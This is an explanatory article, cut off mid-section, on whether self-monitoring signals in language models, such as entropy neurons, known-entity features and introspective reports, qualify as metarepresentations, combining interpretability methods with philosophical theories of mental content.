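# Self-monitoring signals inside language models and whether they are metarepresentations

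## Signals inside a language model and what a metarepresentation is

A language model, such as the one behind a chatbot, is a neural network that takes a piece of text and gives a probability to every fragment of text that could come next. Most of the activity inside it concerns the text's grammar, its subject and the facts it calls for. Over the past few years, researchers have also found activity that varies with something about the model itself. Some neurons make the model's prediction of the next word more or less certain. Some components respond to whether a name is one the model can recall facts about. Experimenters can also often tell from a model's internal states that its answer will be wrong.

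A "self-monitoring signal" is any internal activity that varies with the model's own certainty, knowledge, errors or processing. The term doesn't imply that the signal is a *metarepresentation*, meaning a state that represents another representational state or a property of one, and researchers disagree about whether such signals are. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, took the signals they had found to suggest that models may have "internal representations about their own capabilities". Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argued that the evidence so far is too weak to establish that language models monitor their own states. The disagreement is partly about experiments and partly about what counts as representing something.

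### From a question to a word

Take the question "Which country is Zurich in?" The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words; "Zurich" might stay whole or become "Zur" and "ich". It then looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. In GPT-2, an early and much-studied model from OpenAI, the list has 768 numbers. From there on, each position in the text has its own running vector, the residual stream, and the network's layers work by adding to it. A layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately. Leaving out some rescaling steps, the vector $x^{l}$ that enters layer $l$ leaves it as

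$$x^{l+1} = x^{l} + \text{(attention output)} + \text{(feed-forward output)}$$

According to *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying the insides of models, every step is an addition, so the vector at a late layer is the sum of what earlier components added. A researcher can therefore ask what each component contributed.

Ferrando and colleagues traced how two of Google's Gemma 2 models recall facts about cities, films, songs and basketball players. Early attention heads (the separate units of the attention part) combine information from a name's tokens at its last token. Later heads extract the relevant attribute from that token and move it to the final position of the text, where the model predicts the next word. If the Zurich question works the same way, something that amounts to "Switzerland" forms at "ich" and then moves to the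 end of the question.

At that final position the model rescales the vector to a standard size, a step called layer normalisation, and multiplies it by a matrix called the unembedding. The result is one score for each token in the vocabulary, 50,257 of them in GPT-2. These scores are the logits. A function called softmax turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

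The model then draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and starts again.

Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are: $H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, in bits. It is zero when one token has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads. Suppose only two answers are possible, with a logit of 4 for "Switzerland" and 2 for "Austria". Their probabilities are about 0.88 and 0.12, and the entropy is about 0.53 bits. Halving both logits changes the probabilities to 0.73 and 0.27 and raises the entropy to 0.84 bits, but "Switzerland" is still more likely. A component can therefore change how certain the output is without changing which answer is most likely.

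### What the methods can show

Researchers study units of different sizes inside a model. A neuron is a single unit in a feed-forward layer that adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by a number called its activation. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret individually. Researchers often train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to approximate the model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary, which typically has 16 to 128 times as many entries as the activation vector has numbers. A direction that responds to one recognisable thing, such as food, is called a feature. Features describe the model only as accurately as the autoencoder reconstructs its activations.

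A probe is a small classifier trained to read some property off a model's activations. For example, an experimenter might run a thousand geography questions through a model, label each answer right or wrong, and train a probe to predict the label from the residual stream. Success shows that the activations contain the information but not that the model uses it, so Zhang and colleagues rate the causal strength of probing as weak. A probe could perhaps recover from the activations that the Zurich question has five words, even though this might have no effect on the answer.

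To support a causal claim, the experimenter has to change something. Ablation removes an activation by setting it to zero or to its average value. Steering adds a chosen vector $d$ to the residual stream, with some strength $\alpha$:

$$x^{\text{new}} = x + \alpha d$$

Patching replaces an activation with the one from another run. Zhang and colleagues illustrate it with an experiment by Meng and colleagues on a sentence that places the Space Needle in Seattle. The experimenters added noise to the tokens of "Space Needle" until the probability of "Seattle" dropped, then restored activations from a clean run, one place at a time, to see which restorations raised the probability again. The ones that did were in early feed-forward layers at the landmark's name and in later attention layers at the final token.

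Interventions can push a model into states it would never reach on ordinary text. Ferrando and colleagues, for example, steered with vectors about twice as long as the residual stream they added them to. As a control, they also steered with random features at the same strength, which is important because any large enough change to the residual stream will have some effect. But even a clean result shows only that changing an activity changes the output, not what the activity is about.

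Papers in the field do not always distinguish representations from activations. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explicitly uses the two terms interchangeably. This is harmless when describing an architecture, but it makes every vector in the network a representation, so calling a vector a representation implies nothing about its content.

### States about the world and states about states

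A first-order state is an internal state about the world or the text, such as the activity in the Zurich example that carries "Switzerland" from the name to the end of the question. A metarepresentation is about such a state or one of its properties. For example, the thought "it is raining" is true or false depending on the weather, but the truth of "I believe it is raining" depends on whether I hold that belief, whatever the weather. Metarepresentations can also be about other people's states, as in the thought that John expects rain, but the disputed cases in language models are about the model's own states.

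The ability to represent things does not bring with it the ability to represent representations. *Metarepresentations in an Evolutionary Perspective*, an essay on how the capacity for metarepresentation could have evolved, imagines an organism that has a rich stock of internal representations but no way of treating them as representations. It can represent that it is raining, for example, but never that it is representing this.

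Research on brains already uses this distinction. *How brains build higher order representations of uncertainty* (2025) defines higher-order representations as those that are about first-order ones. They might represent the strength of a first-order representation, the noise in it, or whether its content came from outside or from the brain itself. In the Zurich example, a model could similarly represent its "Switzerland" signal as weak, noisy, or copied from the prompt rather than recalled. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) uses a quiz to make the same distinction in people, where one process generates the answer and another generates the feeling of confidence in it.

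Philosophers dispute how much a state must do to count as a metarepresentation, and the dispute predates research on language models. In the subtitle of *Metacognition and metarepresentation*, Proust (2007) asks whether metacognition presupposes a self-directed theory of mind, that is, an ability to attribute mental states to oneself. In *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational*, Shea (2012) notes that metarepresentation is commonly considered a particularly sophisticated achievement, but argues that signals marking the difference between the reward an animal expected and the one it got are metarepresentational. If Shea is right, quite simple mechanisms may qualify. Requiring a self-directed theory of mind would set a much higher standard.

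### Correlating, altering, representing

Three claims about a signal are easy to run together, and each needs more support than the one before it:

1. The signal correlates with a state of the model. It tends to be high, say, when the model's hold on "Switzerland" is weak.
2. The signal alters what that state does. Raise it, and the same hold on "Switzerland" yields a less certain output.
3. The signal represents that state. Its content is that the hold on "Switzerland" is weak, and it is mistaken if the hold is in fact strong.

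A signal can correlate with an error in a reading, and alter that reading, without representing the error. Take a car's fuel gauge, which is a first-order representation of petrol because the needle stands in for the level in the tank and drivers use it that way. Suppose old wiring makes the needle sit too low at every fuel level when the battery is weak. The battery's voltage then correlates with the gauge's error, and charging the battery raises the needle. Yet nobody would call the voltage a representation of the error, because nothing in the car treats it as one. A much better candidate would be a lamp marked "gauge unreliable" that lights when the needle disagrees with a second sensor. The lamp can be wrong, since it may light when the gauge is fine, and a driver who sees it will discount the needle.

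The battery is a *modulating signal*, meaning that it changes how a first-order state affects the output, whether or not it represents that state. Language models contain such signals. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied "entropy neurons" in the last layer, which change the entropy of the output while mostly leaving the top prediction alone. The effect resembles halving both logits in the example above. Their ablations show that the neurons have this effect, but ablation alone can't show whether the neurons are more like the battery or more like the lamp.

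*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) states in a section heading that the model represents its own entropy internally. In that section, averages of the model's activations trace ordered one-dimensional curves, which is evidence of correlation. An internal signal for surprise also has a causal effect on the entropy of the output, which is evidence of alteration. These findings are enough to show that the model represents its entropy in the loose sense, but whether it does so in the sense of claim 3 is still open.

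A signal can also miss that third claim by being about the wrong thing. Singh and colleagues, who take the point from the philosopher William Ramsey, use the example of the bimetallic strip in a simple thermostat, which bends as the room warms. The bend covaries with temperature, but calling it a representation adds little unless the system uses it as a stand-in for temperature. Even if the system does, the strip represents the room, which makes it a first-order representation. Likewise, a signal that responds to how common a name is in written text would be about names. Because models tend to recall more about common names, the signal would still correlate with what the model can recall, and from outside it could look much like a signal about the model's own knowledge.

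### Why the model's own activations are no shortcut

A signal that a model computes from its own activations is not necessarily about the model, because every layer after the first takes the activations of earlier layers as input. The component that makes a verb agree with its subject works from the model's own activations, and so does the one that moves "Switzerland" to the end of the question. Singh and colleagues give the example of sentiment analysis. A model that labels a film review as positive reads this off its hidden states, and no one concludes that it is introspecting on them.

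The objection that a signal "only responds to the input" does not rule out its being a metarepresentation. Every activation is a function of the input text and the model's fixed weights, so the same objection would apply to a real metarepresentation.

Whether a signal is a metarepresentation depends on its content. Singh and colleagues explain this with a comparison from programming. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values, such as a variable's type, and act on them. Language models always use their hidden states, and the question is whether they also have something like descriptions of those states. A model's accurate report about itself cannot settle this, because unusual activity could directly cause the model to produce the same words without any such description. The relevant evidence is less direct, and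 includes where a signal's information comes from, how widely the signal generalises and what later layers do with it.

Researchers have proposed several candidate self-monitoring signals: neurons that adjust how certain the model is about the next word, features that separate known names from unknown ones, hidden states that predict errors, confidence signals that form once an answer is complete, and models' reports about their own activations when an experimenter asks.

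## How to tell a representation of the model's state from a correlate of it

A feature that activates on names the model can recall nothing about might represent the model's lack of knowledge, the rarity of the name, or nothing at all. Measurements can narrow these options down, but deciding between them also depends on what gives an internal state its content. The same signal can be a metarepresentation on one account of content but not on another.

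### What gives a state its content

Many philosophers think that nothing is a representation unless it can be wrong, so even a perfect correlation would not make a state a representation. On the simplest answer, the crude causal theory, a state represents whatever causes it, which leaves no room for error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) illustrates the problem with Joan, who sees a small fox and comes to believe that there is a cat. If a state's content covers everything that causes it, her belief means "a cat or a small fox" and she is right. Likewise, if the feature for unknown names also fired at misspelt famous names, its content would be "unknown or misspelt" and it could never be wrong.

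Fred Dretske's solution appeals to function. In his strict sense of information, a state can't carry false information, because it indicates a condition only if the condition holds. But a thing can have a function that it fails to perform, as a damaged pineal gland still has the function of secreting melatonin. So Dretske proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating, and misrepresents when it fails to indicate it. A state can acquire this function through learning. In the philosopher Stephen Stich's summary, an inner state comes to cause a movement because it indicates some condition, and from then on its function is to indicate that condition.

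Training might give the components of a language model functions in much the same way. It adjusts the weights to improve the output, so a feature could come to drive hedged answers because it indicates missing knowledge. Karen Neander's definition of function, which she gave for physiology, would not allow this, because it appeals to the inclusive fitness of an organism's ancestors and a network has no ancestors. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes broader accounts on which learning confers functions, and a trained network plausibly has functions on those accounts.

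Even when a state clearly has a function, it can be unclear which one. Dretske's example is a marine bacterium with tiny magnets inside it, which steer it towards magnetic north and so down into oxygen-poor sediment. Someone who holds a bar magnet nearby can lead it upwards to its death. The magnets have then misrepresented where the sediment is if their function is to indicate oxygen-poor sediment, but they have made no mistake if their function is to indicate the local magnetic field. The same problem arises if the feature for unknown names works by detecting rare names, and it fires on a rare name that the model knows well. This is an error if the feature's function is to indicate that the model doesn't know a name, but not if its function is to indicate that a name is rare. Dretske later added that the creature must be able to learn any number of new ways to detect the same condition,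 so that the state's content could not be a fixed list of cues. Whether this solves the problem is controversial.

Ruth Millikan's account puts more weight on how a signal is used. On her view, one system produces a representation and another consumes it, and the representation's content is the condition that must hold for the consumer to do its job in the normal way. A frog's visual system produces a signal in response to small, dark, moving objects, and its prey-catching system responds by darting out the tongue. The prey-catching system's job is to provide food, so the signal means that there is food, not just that there is something small, dark and moving. David Papineau's *Teleosemantics* gives the example of vervet monkeys, which run into trees at one alarm call, look up at another and look down at a third. The calls are about leopards, eagles and snakes respectively, because those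 are the dangers each response helps against.

This way of assigning content may be too generous to self-monitoring signals. Paul Pietroski objected to it with a story about imaginary creatures called kimu. A mutation puts some of them into a pleasant brain state when they see red, so each morning they climb the nearest hill, where there is something red to see. This keeps them away from the predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. On Millikan's account, the brain state seems to represent the absence of predators, although the kimu respond only to red. Similarly, a language model could have a feature that responds only to rare spellings, which training has connected to refusals because the model is usually wrong about things with rare spellings. On Millikan's account, one could say that the feature represents the model's lack of an answer.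 Anyone who shares Pietroski's intuition will say that it represents a rare spelling, and no further measurement of the feature would settle which of them is right.

Correspondence in structure also plays a part in Millikan's account. The length and direction of a honey bee's waggle run vary with the distance and direction of nectar. An activation that rises steadily with the model's uncertainty has a simple version of this property. But structural correspondence alone is common. The activation would also correspond to the difficulty of the question, or the rarity of its words, if those increase with uncertainty. For Millikan, the correspondence matters because the consumer depends on it.

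The debate has paid less attention to whether a state counts as a representation at all than to what its content is. William Ramsey's "job description challenge", as Singh and colleagues explain it, is that calling something a representation should explain something that calling it a reliable causal relay does not. The thermostat's bimetallic strip may fail this challenge, but it plausibly meets Dretske's definition, because its maker put it there to indicate temperature. Singh and colleagues don't try to settle what fixes content, and they cite Dretske, Millikan, Ramsey, and Shea's book *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) for the range of answers. They hold that if a circuit much like those behind ordinary behaviour can explain a model's report about itself, there is no reason to call the report introspective.

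### A demanding notion of metarepresentation and a lighter one

Sperber (2000), in the *Introduction* to a collection of essays on metarepresentation, uses the word for any representation of a representation, whether the latter is in someone's head or in public, like a spoken sentence. On a narrower notion, which goes back largely to the psychologist Josef Perner, a metarepresentation represents a state *as* a representation, that is, as something with a content that may be true or false. The usual evidence that children have metarepresentations in this sense is that they understand false beliefs. A child who expects a friend to look for a toy where the friend wrongly thinks it is must distinguish the friend's belief from the toy's real location.

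In a comment on two theories of how people understand each other, Perner also distinguishes a transition between mental states from a mental state that represents that transition. Suppose I want to know what John will conclude from the dark clouds. I could reason about John's beliefs, using thoughts of the form "John believes that...". Or I could reason about the clouds myself, conclude that it will rain, and attribute this conclusion to John. In the second case I think only about the weather until the last step, when I think about John's belief. Singh and colleagues point out that a language model could predict its own answers like this. It would work out its answer internally and read the requested property off the result, with no state that represents the process.

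To meet the demanding notion of metarepresentation in the Zurich example, a model would need a state that represents, roughly, that its own "Switzerland" activity attributes a country to Zurich and that this attribution may be false. A single number that varies only in strength can't represent either the content of the activity or the possibility that the content is false. So a single neuron or direction almost certainly doesn't meet this notion on its own, however accurately it tracks the model's errors.

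The lighter notion requires only that a state represent some property of a representational state, such as its reliability. The "gauge unreliable" lamp in the car would qualify even though it doesn't indicate what the needle shows or that the needle stands for petrol. A model would need a state whose content is, for example, that the answer it has recalled is unreliable. This notion is much easier to satisfy, but it should count only properties that a state has because it represents something, such as its accuracy. Otherwise it would include the reading of a sensor that measures a memory chip's temperature, which represents a property of something that stores representations but which nobody would call a metarepresentation.

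### When a model's report counts as introspective

Jack Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, faced the same problem for reports in words. He works at Anthropic, and he tested whether its Claude models notice when an experimenter adds a concept to their activations. He counts a model's description of its internal state as introspective if it meets four criteria:

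1. Accuracy: the description is true of the state.
2. Grounding: the description causally depends on the state, so it would change if the state were different.
3. Internality: the influence runs inside the model, and not through text the model has already written.
4. Metacognitive representation: the description derives from an internal representation *of* the state, and is not just the state translated directly into words.

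A model that describes itself as a transformer-based language model is correct, but it may only be repeating what it learned in training, in which case the description is ungrounded. If a model infers that someone has steered it because it has been writing about one subject for several sentences, its report fails the internality criterion, since the inference relies on text the model has already written.

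The fourth criterion excludes a case that would pass the other three. Suppose an experimenter asks a model what it is thinking about while stimulating neurons that make it more likely to produce the word "love". The model begins with "I am thinking about", and the stimulation makes "love" the next word. The sentence is accurate, it depends on the stimulated state, and the influence is internal. But nothing in the model registered that it had a thought about love before the word came out.

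Lindsey claims only indirect evidence of such representations. He asks the model whether it notices an unexpected thought, because injecting the concept "love" doesn't by itself produce the answer "yes". Something in the model must turn the presence of the injected concept into a yes-or-no answer. He allows that it may represent only a property of the thought, such as being unusual in its context, which is the lighter notion. But the yes-or-no question rules out only the direct route from the concept "love" to the word "love". A simple anomaly detector connected to the word "yes" would also answer correctly, and we would still need to establish whether that detector represents anything about the model.

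### Five tests

In an appendix, Singh and colleagues name three properties that would make stronger evidence: the signal should generalise as its content requires, later processes should use it as information about the model's processing, and its content should be distinguishable from the cue that triggers it. They call this evidence defeasible and offer no criterion that would settle the matter. Their argument also depends on whether the signal has privileged access to the model's states and whether its mechanism is separable from the first-order one, which makes five tests in total.

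In the *source test*, an experimenter checks whether the signal can be predicted from the input text alone, by training a classifier on the vectors the model assigns to its tokens before any layer processes them. If the predictions match the signal, the experiment gives no reason to think that the signal depends on anything inside the model. The signal could still be a metarepresentation, though. If a model knows a lot about common names and little about rare ones, the text alone will predict a real representation of its knowledge quite well. Whether a signal passes also depends on how powerful the classifier is. A full copy of the model could predict every signal from the text, so Song and colleagues, whose work Singh and colleagues discuss, compare a model's self-reports with any process available to an outsider that uses no more computation. A signal that passes may still be first-order.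 The "Switzerland" activity is first-order, for example, but it depends on what the model learned in training as well as on the text.

A *separation test* checks whether a signal can vary independently of the first-order state. Confidence shows why the test is necessary. In the Zurich example, the scores were 4 for "Switzerland" and 2 for "Austria". The sign of the difference, $4 - 2$, determines the likelier answer, and its size determines how confident the model is. If the size tends to be larger when the answer is right, confidence will predict accuracy even though the model has only one state, which an observer reads in two ways. To run the test, an experimenter could patch the signal and check whether the difference in scores stays the same, or change the difference and check whether the signal always changes with it.

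Passing the separation test shows that a signal is distinct from the state it might represent, but not that it represents that state. For example, the model's record of what language the question is in would also vary independently of the answer without being about it. Failing the test doesn't rule out metarepresentation either. Singh and colleagues treat separability as an experimental sign of metarepresentation rather than part of its definition, because some second-order theories of introspection take no position on it.

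The *generality test* first needs a claim about what a signal represents, because that determines how widely the signal should respond. A feature that represents abnormal processing in the model should respond to many kinds of abnormality, while one that represents a property of a particular layer can respond more narrowly. A signal that fails the test may represent something more modest than claimed, or it may represent what its discoverers claimed but detect it badly, as a smoke alarm that misses smouldering fires is still about fire. A signal may pass because it responds to one broad first-order cue, such as strange text, or because several narrow detectors feed the same output.

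Under Millikan's theory, the central test is whether later processing uses the signal as information about the model's own state (the *use test*). Singh and colleagues name calibration, hedging and control as possible uses. An experimenter can raise the signal and see whether the model hedges more, but this isn't enough, since a car's battery also moves the needle of the fuel gauge without representing the fuel level. It would be better evidence if the same signal led to different responses in different situations, each of which made sense given the signal's supposed content. A signal that an answer is unreliable might make the model hedge when a user asks for a fact, make it search the prompt if it includes a reference text, and have no effect when the user wants a guess.

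On Millikan's account, a signal that nothing reads is a correlate. This is a serious possibility for directions found with a probe, since the probe may be the only thing that ever reads them. But showing that nothing reads a signal is difficult, because a model can have several routes to the same behaviour, and removing one may change little. Even if something does read the signal, the kimu problem remains. Hedging is a sensible response both to an unreliable answer and to a rare name, so a signal that makes the model hedge could represent either.

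The last test, the *error test*, checks whether the signal follows its supposed content or the triggering cue when the two differ. An experimenter could collect rare names that the model knows well and common names that it knows badly, and see which ones activate the feature for unknown names. If the badly known names do, rarity isn't driving it, though some other cue that the experimenter hasn't thought of might be. If the rare names do, the feature could represent rarity, or it could represent missing knowledge and be mistaken, like the bacterium's magnets. Every representation depends on some cue and will go wrong when the cue misleads, so this second result shows only that the signal alone gives no reason to prefer missing knowledge to rarity as its content. That reason would have to come from how later processing uses the signal, or from the signal's function.

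### A rule that prints "my activations were altered"

Singh and colleagues give the example of a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the length of a hidden state exceeds a threshold. The length of a vector $h$ is $\lVert h \rVert = \sqrt{\sum_i h_i^2}$. If an experimenter steers by adding a direction $d$ of length 1 with strength $\alpha$, the new length is

$$\lVert h + \alpha d \rVert = \sqrt{\lVert h \rVert^2 + 2\alpha\,(h \cdot d) + \alpha^2}$$

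where $h \cdot d$ is positive if the two vectors point in similar directions, zero if they are at right angles, and negative if they point in opposite ones. Say the vector usually has length 10 and the threshold is 12. Adding a direction at right angles with strength 8 gives $\sqrt{100 + 64} \approx 12.8$, and the rule prints its sentence. Adding the direction exactly opposite to $h$ with the same strength gives a length of 2, and the rule prints nothing. Some unusual text might also produce a vector of length 13 with no intervention at all. There are four combinations:

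| | Long vector | Short vector |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Length 12.8: prints, correctly | Length 2: prints nothing, misses the intervention |
| No intervention | Length 13: prints, wrongly | Length 10: prints nothing, correctly |

In an experiment that includes only the top left and bottom right cells, the rule would be 100% accurate and indistinguishable from a mechanism that monitored the activations for interference. With equal numbers of trials in all four cells, the rule's accuracy would fall to 50%, the same as guessing.

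The rule passes the source test because the same text can go through the model with and without steering, so nothing in the text predicts which runs will produce the sentence. It also passes the separation test, at least if it reads the last vector before the model rescales it to a standard size. Doubling every number in that vector doubles its length, but the rescaling cancels this, so the scores for "Switzerland" and "Austria" don't change. A rule with one comparison can therefore pass two of the five tests just by measuring something internal that the answer doesn't depend on.

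The rule does badly on the generality test. "Altered" covers ablation, which often shortens a vector, and patching, which may replace a vector with another of the same length, and the rule would miss both. It would do perfectly if the claim were only that it responds to long vectors. The rule also does badly on the use test, since it prints a sentence and nothing else happens. The sentence is about the model because of what its words mean in English, and the rule doesn't acquire that meaning by printing them. If a programmer replaced the words with "the weather is fine", the mechanism would work exactly as before.

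The error test corresponds to the top right and bottom left cells, and in both the rule follows the length. Failures to identify interventions do not all count equally against a mechanism. Singh and colleagues note that a genuine monitor might represent the content of the model's states but not their origin, and would then be unable to tell an injected state from an ordinary one. Conversely, a mechanism could identify steering perfectly by learning its typical signature, with no second-order representation. But the only claim for the threshold rule was that it represents alteration, and its output in those two cells does not support that claim.

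If a representation has to serve later processing as information about the model's state, the rule doesn't represent that the model's activations were altered. It also fails Ramsey's challenge, since "it responds to long vectors" explains everything it does. The case is less clear on Dretske's view. If an engineer wrote the rule to catch interventions, or training produced it because long vectors usually went with them, it plausibly has the function of indicating interventions, and it misrepresents in the bottom left cell. One could even call it a metarepresentation in a very light sense, although it's doubtful that representing something is what gives a state the property of having been tampered with. However the rule came about, it fails on the demanding notion, because it doesn't treat the vector as having content.

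## Neurons that raise or lower the certainty of the next word

Doubling a model's last vector leaves the scores for the next word unchanged, but lengthening it in only some directions changes them. Entropy neurons make predictions less certain in this way. Shahar Katz and Yonatan Belinkov noticed these neurons in GPT-2 in 2023 and speculated that they add a constant bias to the residual stream. Wes Gurnee and colleagues independently discovered and named them, and found that raising their activation changed the entropy of the output more than raising that of other neurons did. Stolfo and colleagues then worked out the mechanism.

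### Lengthening the last vector

Entropy neurons stood out because their weights are large but seem to do nothing. Training usually includes weight decay, which keeps pulling all weights towards zero, so a neuron tends to keep a long output vector $w_{\text{out}}$ only if the vector improves the model's predictions. Yet these vectors have almost no direct effect on the logits. To measure this, Stolfo and colleagues multiplied a neuron's vector by the unembedding matrix, which gives the amount the neuron adds to each token's score, and took the variance over the vocabulary:

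$$\text{LogitVar}(w_{\text{out}}) = \text{Var}_t\left(\frac{w_U^{(t)} \cdot w_{\text{out}}}{\lVert w_U^{(t)} \rVert\,\lVert w_{\text{out}} \rVert}\right)$$

Here $w_U^{(t)}$ is the row of the unembedding matrix for token $t$, and the division makes the measure independent of how long the vectors are. If the variance is low, the neuron adds nearly the same amount to every score. This makes almost no difference to the probabilities, because softmax cancels any constant $c$ that all the scores share:

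$$\frac{e^{z_i + c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j + c}} = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

So why would training preserve these neurons? The answer begins with an odd property of the unembedding matrix $W_U$. It produces far more scores than it has inputs, so one would expect every direction in GPT-2 Small's 768-dimensional space to affect some of them. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits the matrix into 768 perpendicular input directions, each with a number that gives how strongly the matrix responds to it. Stolfo and colleagues found that these numbers drop almost to zero at around the 755th. The last 12 directions or so form an "effective null space", where a vector can have a large component that the scores hardly reflect. The entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small write almost exclusively into these directions. If $V_0$ contains the 12 directions as its columns, the share of a neuron's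 output that falls into them is

$$\rho = \frac{\lVert V_0^{T} w_{\text{out}} \rVert}{\lVert w_{\text{out}} \rVert}$$

The second part of the answer is layer normalisation, which subtracts the average from the last vector and then divides by the standard deviation of its entries. For a centred vector $x$ with $d$ entries, this amounts to dividing by $\lVert x \rVert / \sqrt{d}$. Let $x = r + s$, where $r$ is the part that the unembedding responds to and $s$ is the part in the null space. Leaving out a learned scale and shift, which one can fold into $W_U$, the logits are

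$$z \approx \sqrt{d}\;\frac{W_U\, r}{\sqrt{\lVert r \rVert^2 + \lVert s \rVert^2}}$$

The null-space part $s$ appears only in the denominator, so when an entropy neuron lengthens $s$, all the logits shrink by the same factor. For example, if $r$ has length 10 and $s$ is zero, the whole vector has length 10. If an entropy neuron then raises the length of $s$ to 17.3, the whole vector's length becomes $\sqrt{100 + 300} = 20$, and every logit halves.

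Suppose the logits for the Zurich question were 4 for "Switzerland", 2 for "Austria" and 0 for "Germany":

| | Switzerland | Austria | Germany | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logits | 4 | 2 | 0 | |
| Probabilities | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 | 0.64 bits |
| Halved logits | 2 | 1 | 0 | |
| Probabilities | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 1.20 bits |

The entropy nearly doubles and the ranking stays the same. A mechanism that does this helps when the model would otherwise be overconfident. Training minimises the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the next token is "Switzerland", halving the logits raises the loss from 0.14 to 0.41. If it is "Germany", the loss falls from 4.14 to 2.41. So if "Germany" were the only other token that ever came next, halving would reduce the average loss as long as "Switzerland" was wrong more than about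 13% of the time.

### Does the effect really go through the normalisation?

Ordinary ablation shows that a neuron matters but not how its effect reaches the output. Stolfo and colleagues therefore measured the effect of ablating each neuron in two ways. They set the activation $n_i$ of neuron $i$ to its average $\bar{n}_i$, which changes the last vector to

$$x^{-i} = x + (\bar{n}_i - n_i)\, w_{\text{out}}^{(i)}$$

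The total effect (TE) is the average absolute change in loss when the neuron is ablated and the normalisation recomputes its divisor from the new vector. The direct effect (DE) is the same average with the divisor fixed at its value before the ablation, so the neuron can no longer act by changing the vector's length. The share of the neuron's effect that depends on the normalisation is $1 - \text{DE}/\text{TE}$.

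The experiment used 25,600 tokens of web text in GPT-2 Small and compared six entropy neurons with 100 randomly chosen neurons. The total and direct effects of the random neurons did not differ significantly. For the entropy neurons, the total effect was much larger than the direct effect, which in some cases was only a small fraction of the total. The neurons with the largest share of their output in the null space also depended most on the normalisation, as the proposed mechanism predicts.

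The same pattern appeared, with varying strength, in GPT-2 Medium, two Pythia models, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B. The normalisation accounted for about 80% of the effect in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30–40% in Pythia and Gemma. Stolfo and colleagues suggest that dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network, may explain some of the variation. Of two versions of a small Pythia model that differed only in dropout, the one trained with it had an unembedding matrix with a more pronounced null space.

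A stronger check is to remove the normalisation altogether. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) replaced every normalisation layer in the GPT-2 models with division by a fixed number, retraining briefly after each replacement. If entropy neurons work by changing the divisor, they should have no effect in these models. Ablating any of the three strongest entropy neurons raised the loss in the original GPT-2 Medium, but had no effect in the version without normalisation. Retraining explains part of this drop, because ablation also had a smaller effect in a control model that Baroni and colleagues retrained with its normalisation intact, though it still had some effect there.

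The models without normalisation were also overconfident. GPT-2 Medium's average output entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and its predicted probabilities matched its accuracy less well. Baroni and colleagues thought that the loss of these neurons could not fully explain the increase in overconfidence, so a model's calibration must depend on other things as well.

### Hedging on repeated text

Stolfo and colleagues then tested how the strongest entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small affects predictions on ordinary text. They set its activation back to the average whenever it rose above the average, and compared the loss on each token with and without this change. The neuron slightly increased the loss where the model was right and greatly reduced it where the model was confidently wrong. In one passage, the model predicted "otherapy" after "Mes" with high confidence, and the neuron was active there and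 reduced the loss. Stolfo and colleagues call this hedging. The strongest entropy neuron in LLaMA2 7B had the same two effects.

A neuron can hedge without detecting which predictions are wrong. It lowers certainty on good and bad predictions alike, which reduces the average loss if the bad ones would otherwise have added enough to it. A signal that was high only on the predictions that turned out wrong would be much more informative.

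The clearest case is repeated text. Models have attention heads, known as induction heads, that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever came after it. Stolfo and colleagues repeated stretches of 100 tokens to make sequences of 200. In the second half, GPT-2 Small could copy from the first. Its loss and entropy dropped sharply, and the activation of four of the six entropy neurons changed substantially. Holding the strongest neuron at its average activation from the first half reduced the entropy in the second half by up to 70%. In natural text where a sequence of six tokens recurs, the reduction was up to 20%.

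One neuron seems to specialise in the start of repeated text. It is most active on the first few repeated tokens and less active after that. This makes sense because a repeated "Mr." could be followed by "Smith" again or by a different name, so the model should become more confident only once the repeat has gone on for a while.

Stolfo and colleagues also traced what activates these neurons. When they disabled one induction head by making it attend to the first token of the sequence, the strongest neuron's activation fell from about 9 to about 4. When they replaced the head's output with its average output over repeated text, the activation was still about 8. The average can't encode which token the head is copying, so most of the neuron's response must depend on a generic signal that copying is happening. Adding the same average to the first half of the sequence, where nothing had repeated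 yet, had little effect, so that signal isn't enough by itself. The heads had no strong direct influence on five of the six neurons, and the signal probably passes through feed-forward layers 8 to 10 and an attention head in the last layer.

### Neurons that push towards or away from common words

Certainty also depends on how far the model departs from simply guessing common words. With no information about the context, the best prediction is the frequency distribution, which gives each token the probability with which it occurs in the training data. Stolfo and colleagues measured the distance between this distribution and the model's output with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

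$$D_{\text{KL}}(P_{\text{freq}} \,\|\, P_{\text{model}}) = \sum_t P_{\text{freq}}(t)\,\log\frac{P_{\text{freq}}(t)}{P_{\text{model}}(t)}$$

which is zero when the two are identical. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the output tended to be closer to the frequency distribution when its entropy was high.

They then found neurons that change this distance, which they called "token frequency neurons". These neurons add to each logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency, or subtract from it. The direction of this change is a vector over the vocabulary,

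$$v_{\text{freq},t} = \log P_{\text{freq}}(t) - \text{mean}(\log P_{\text{freq}})$$

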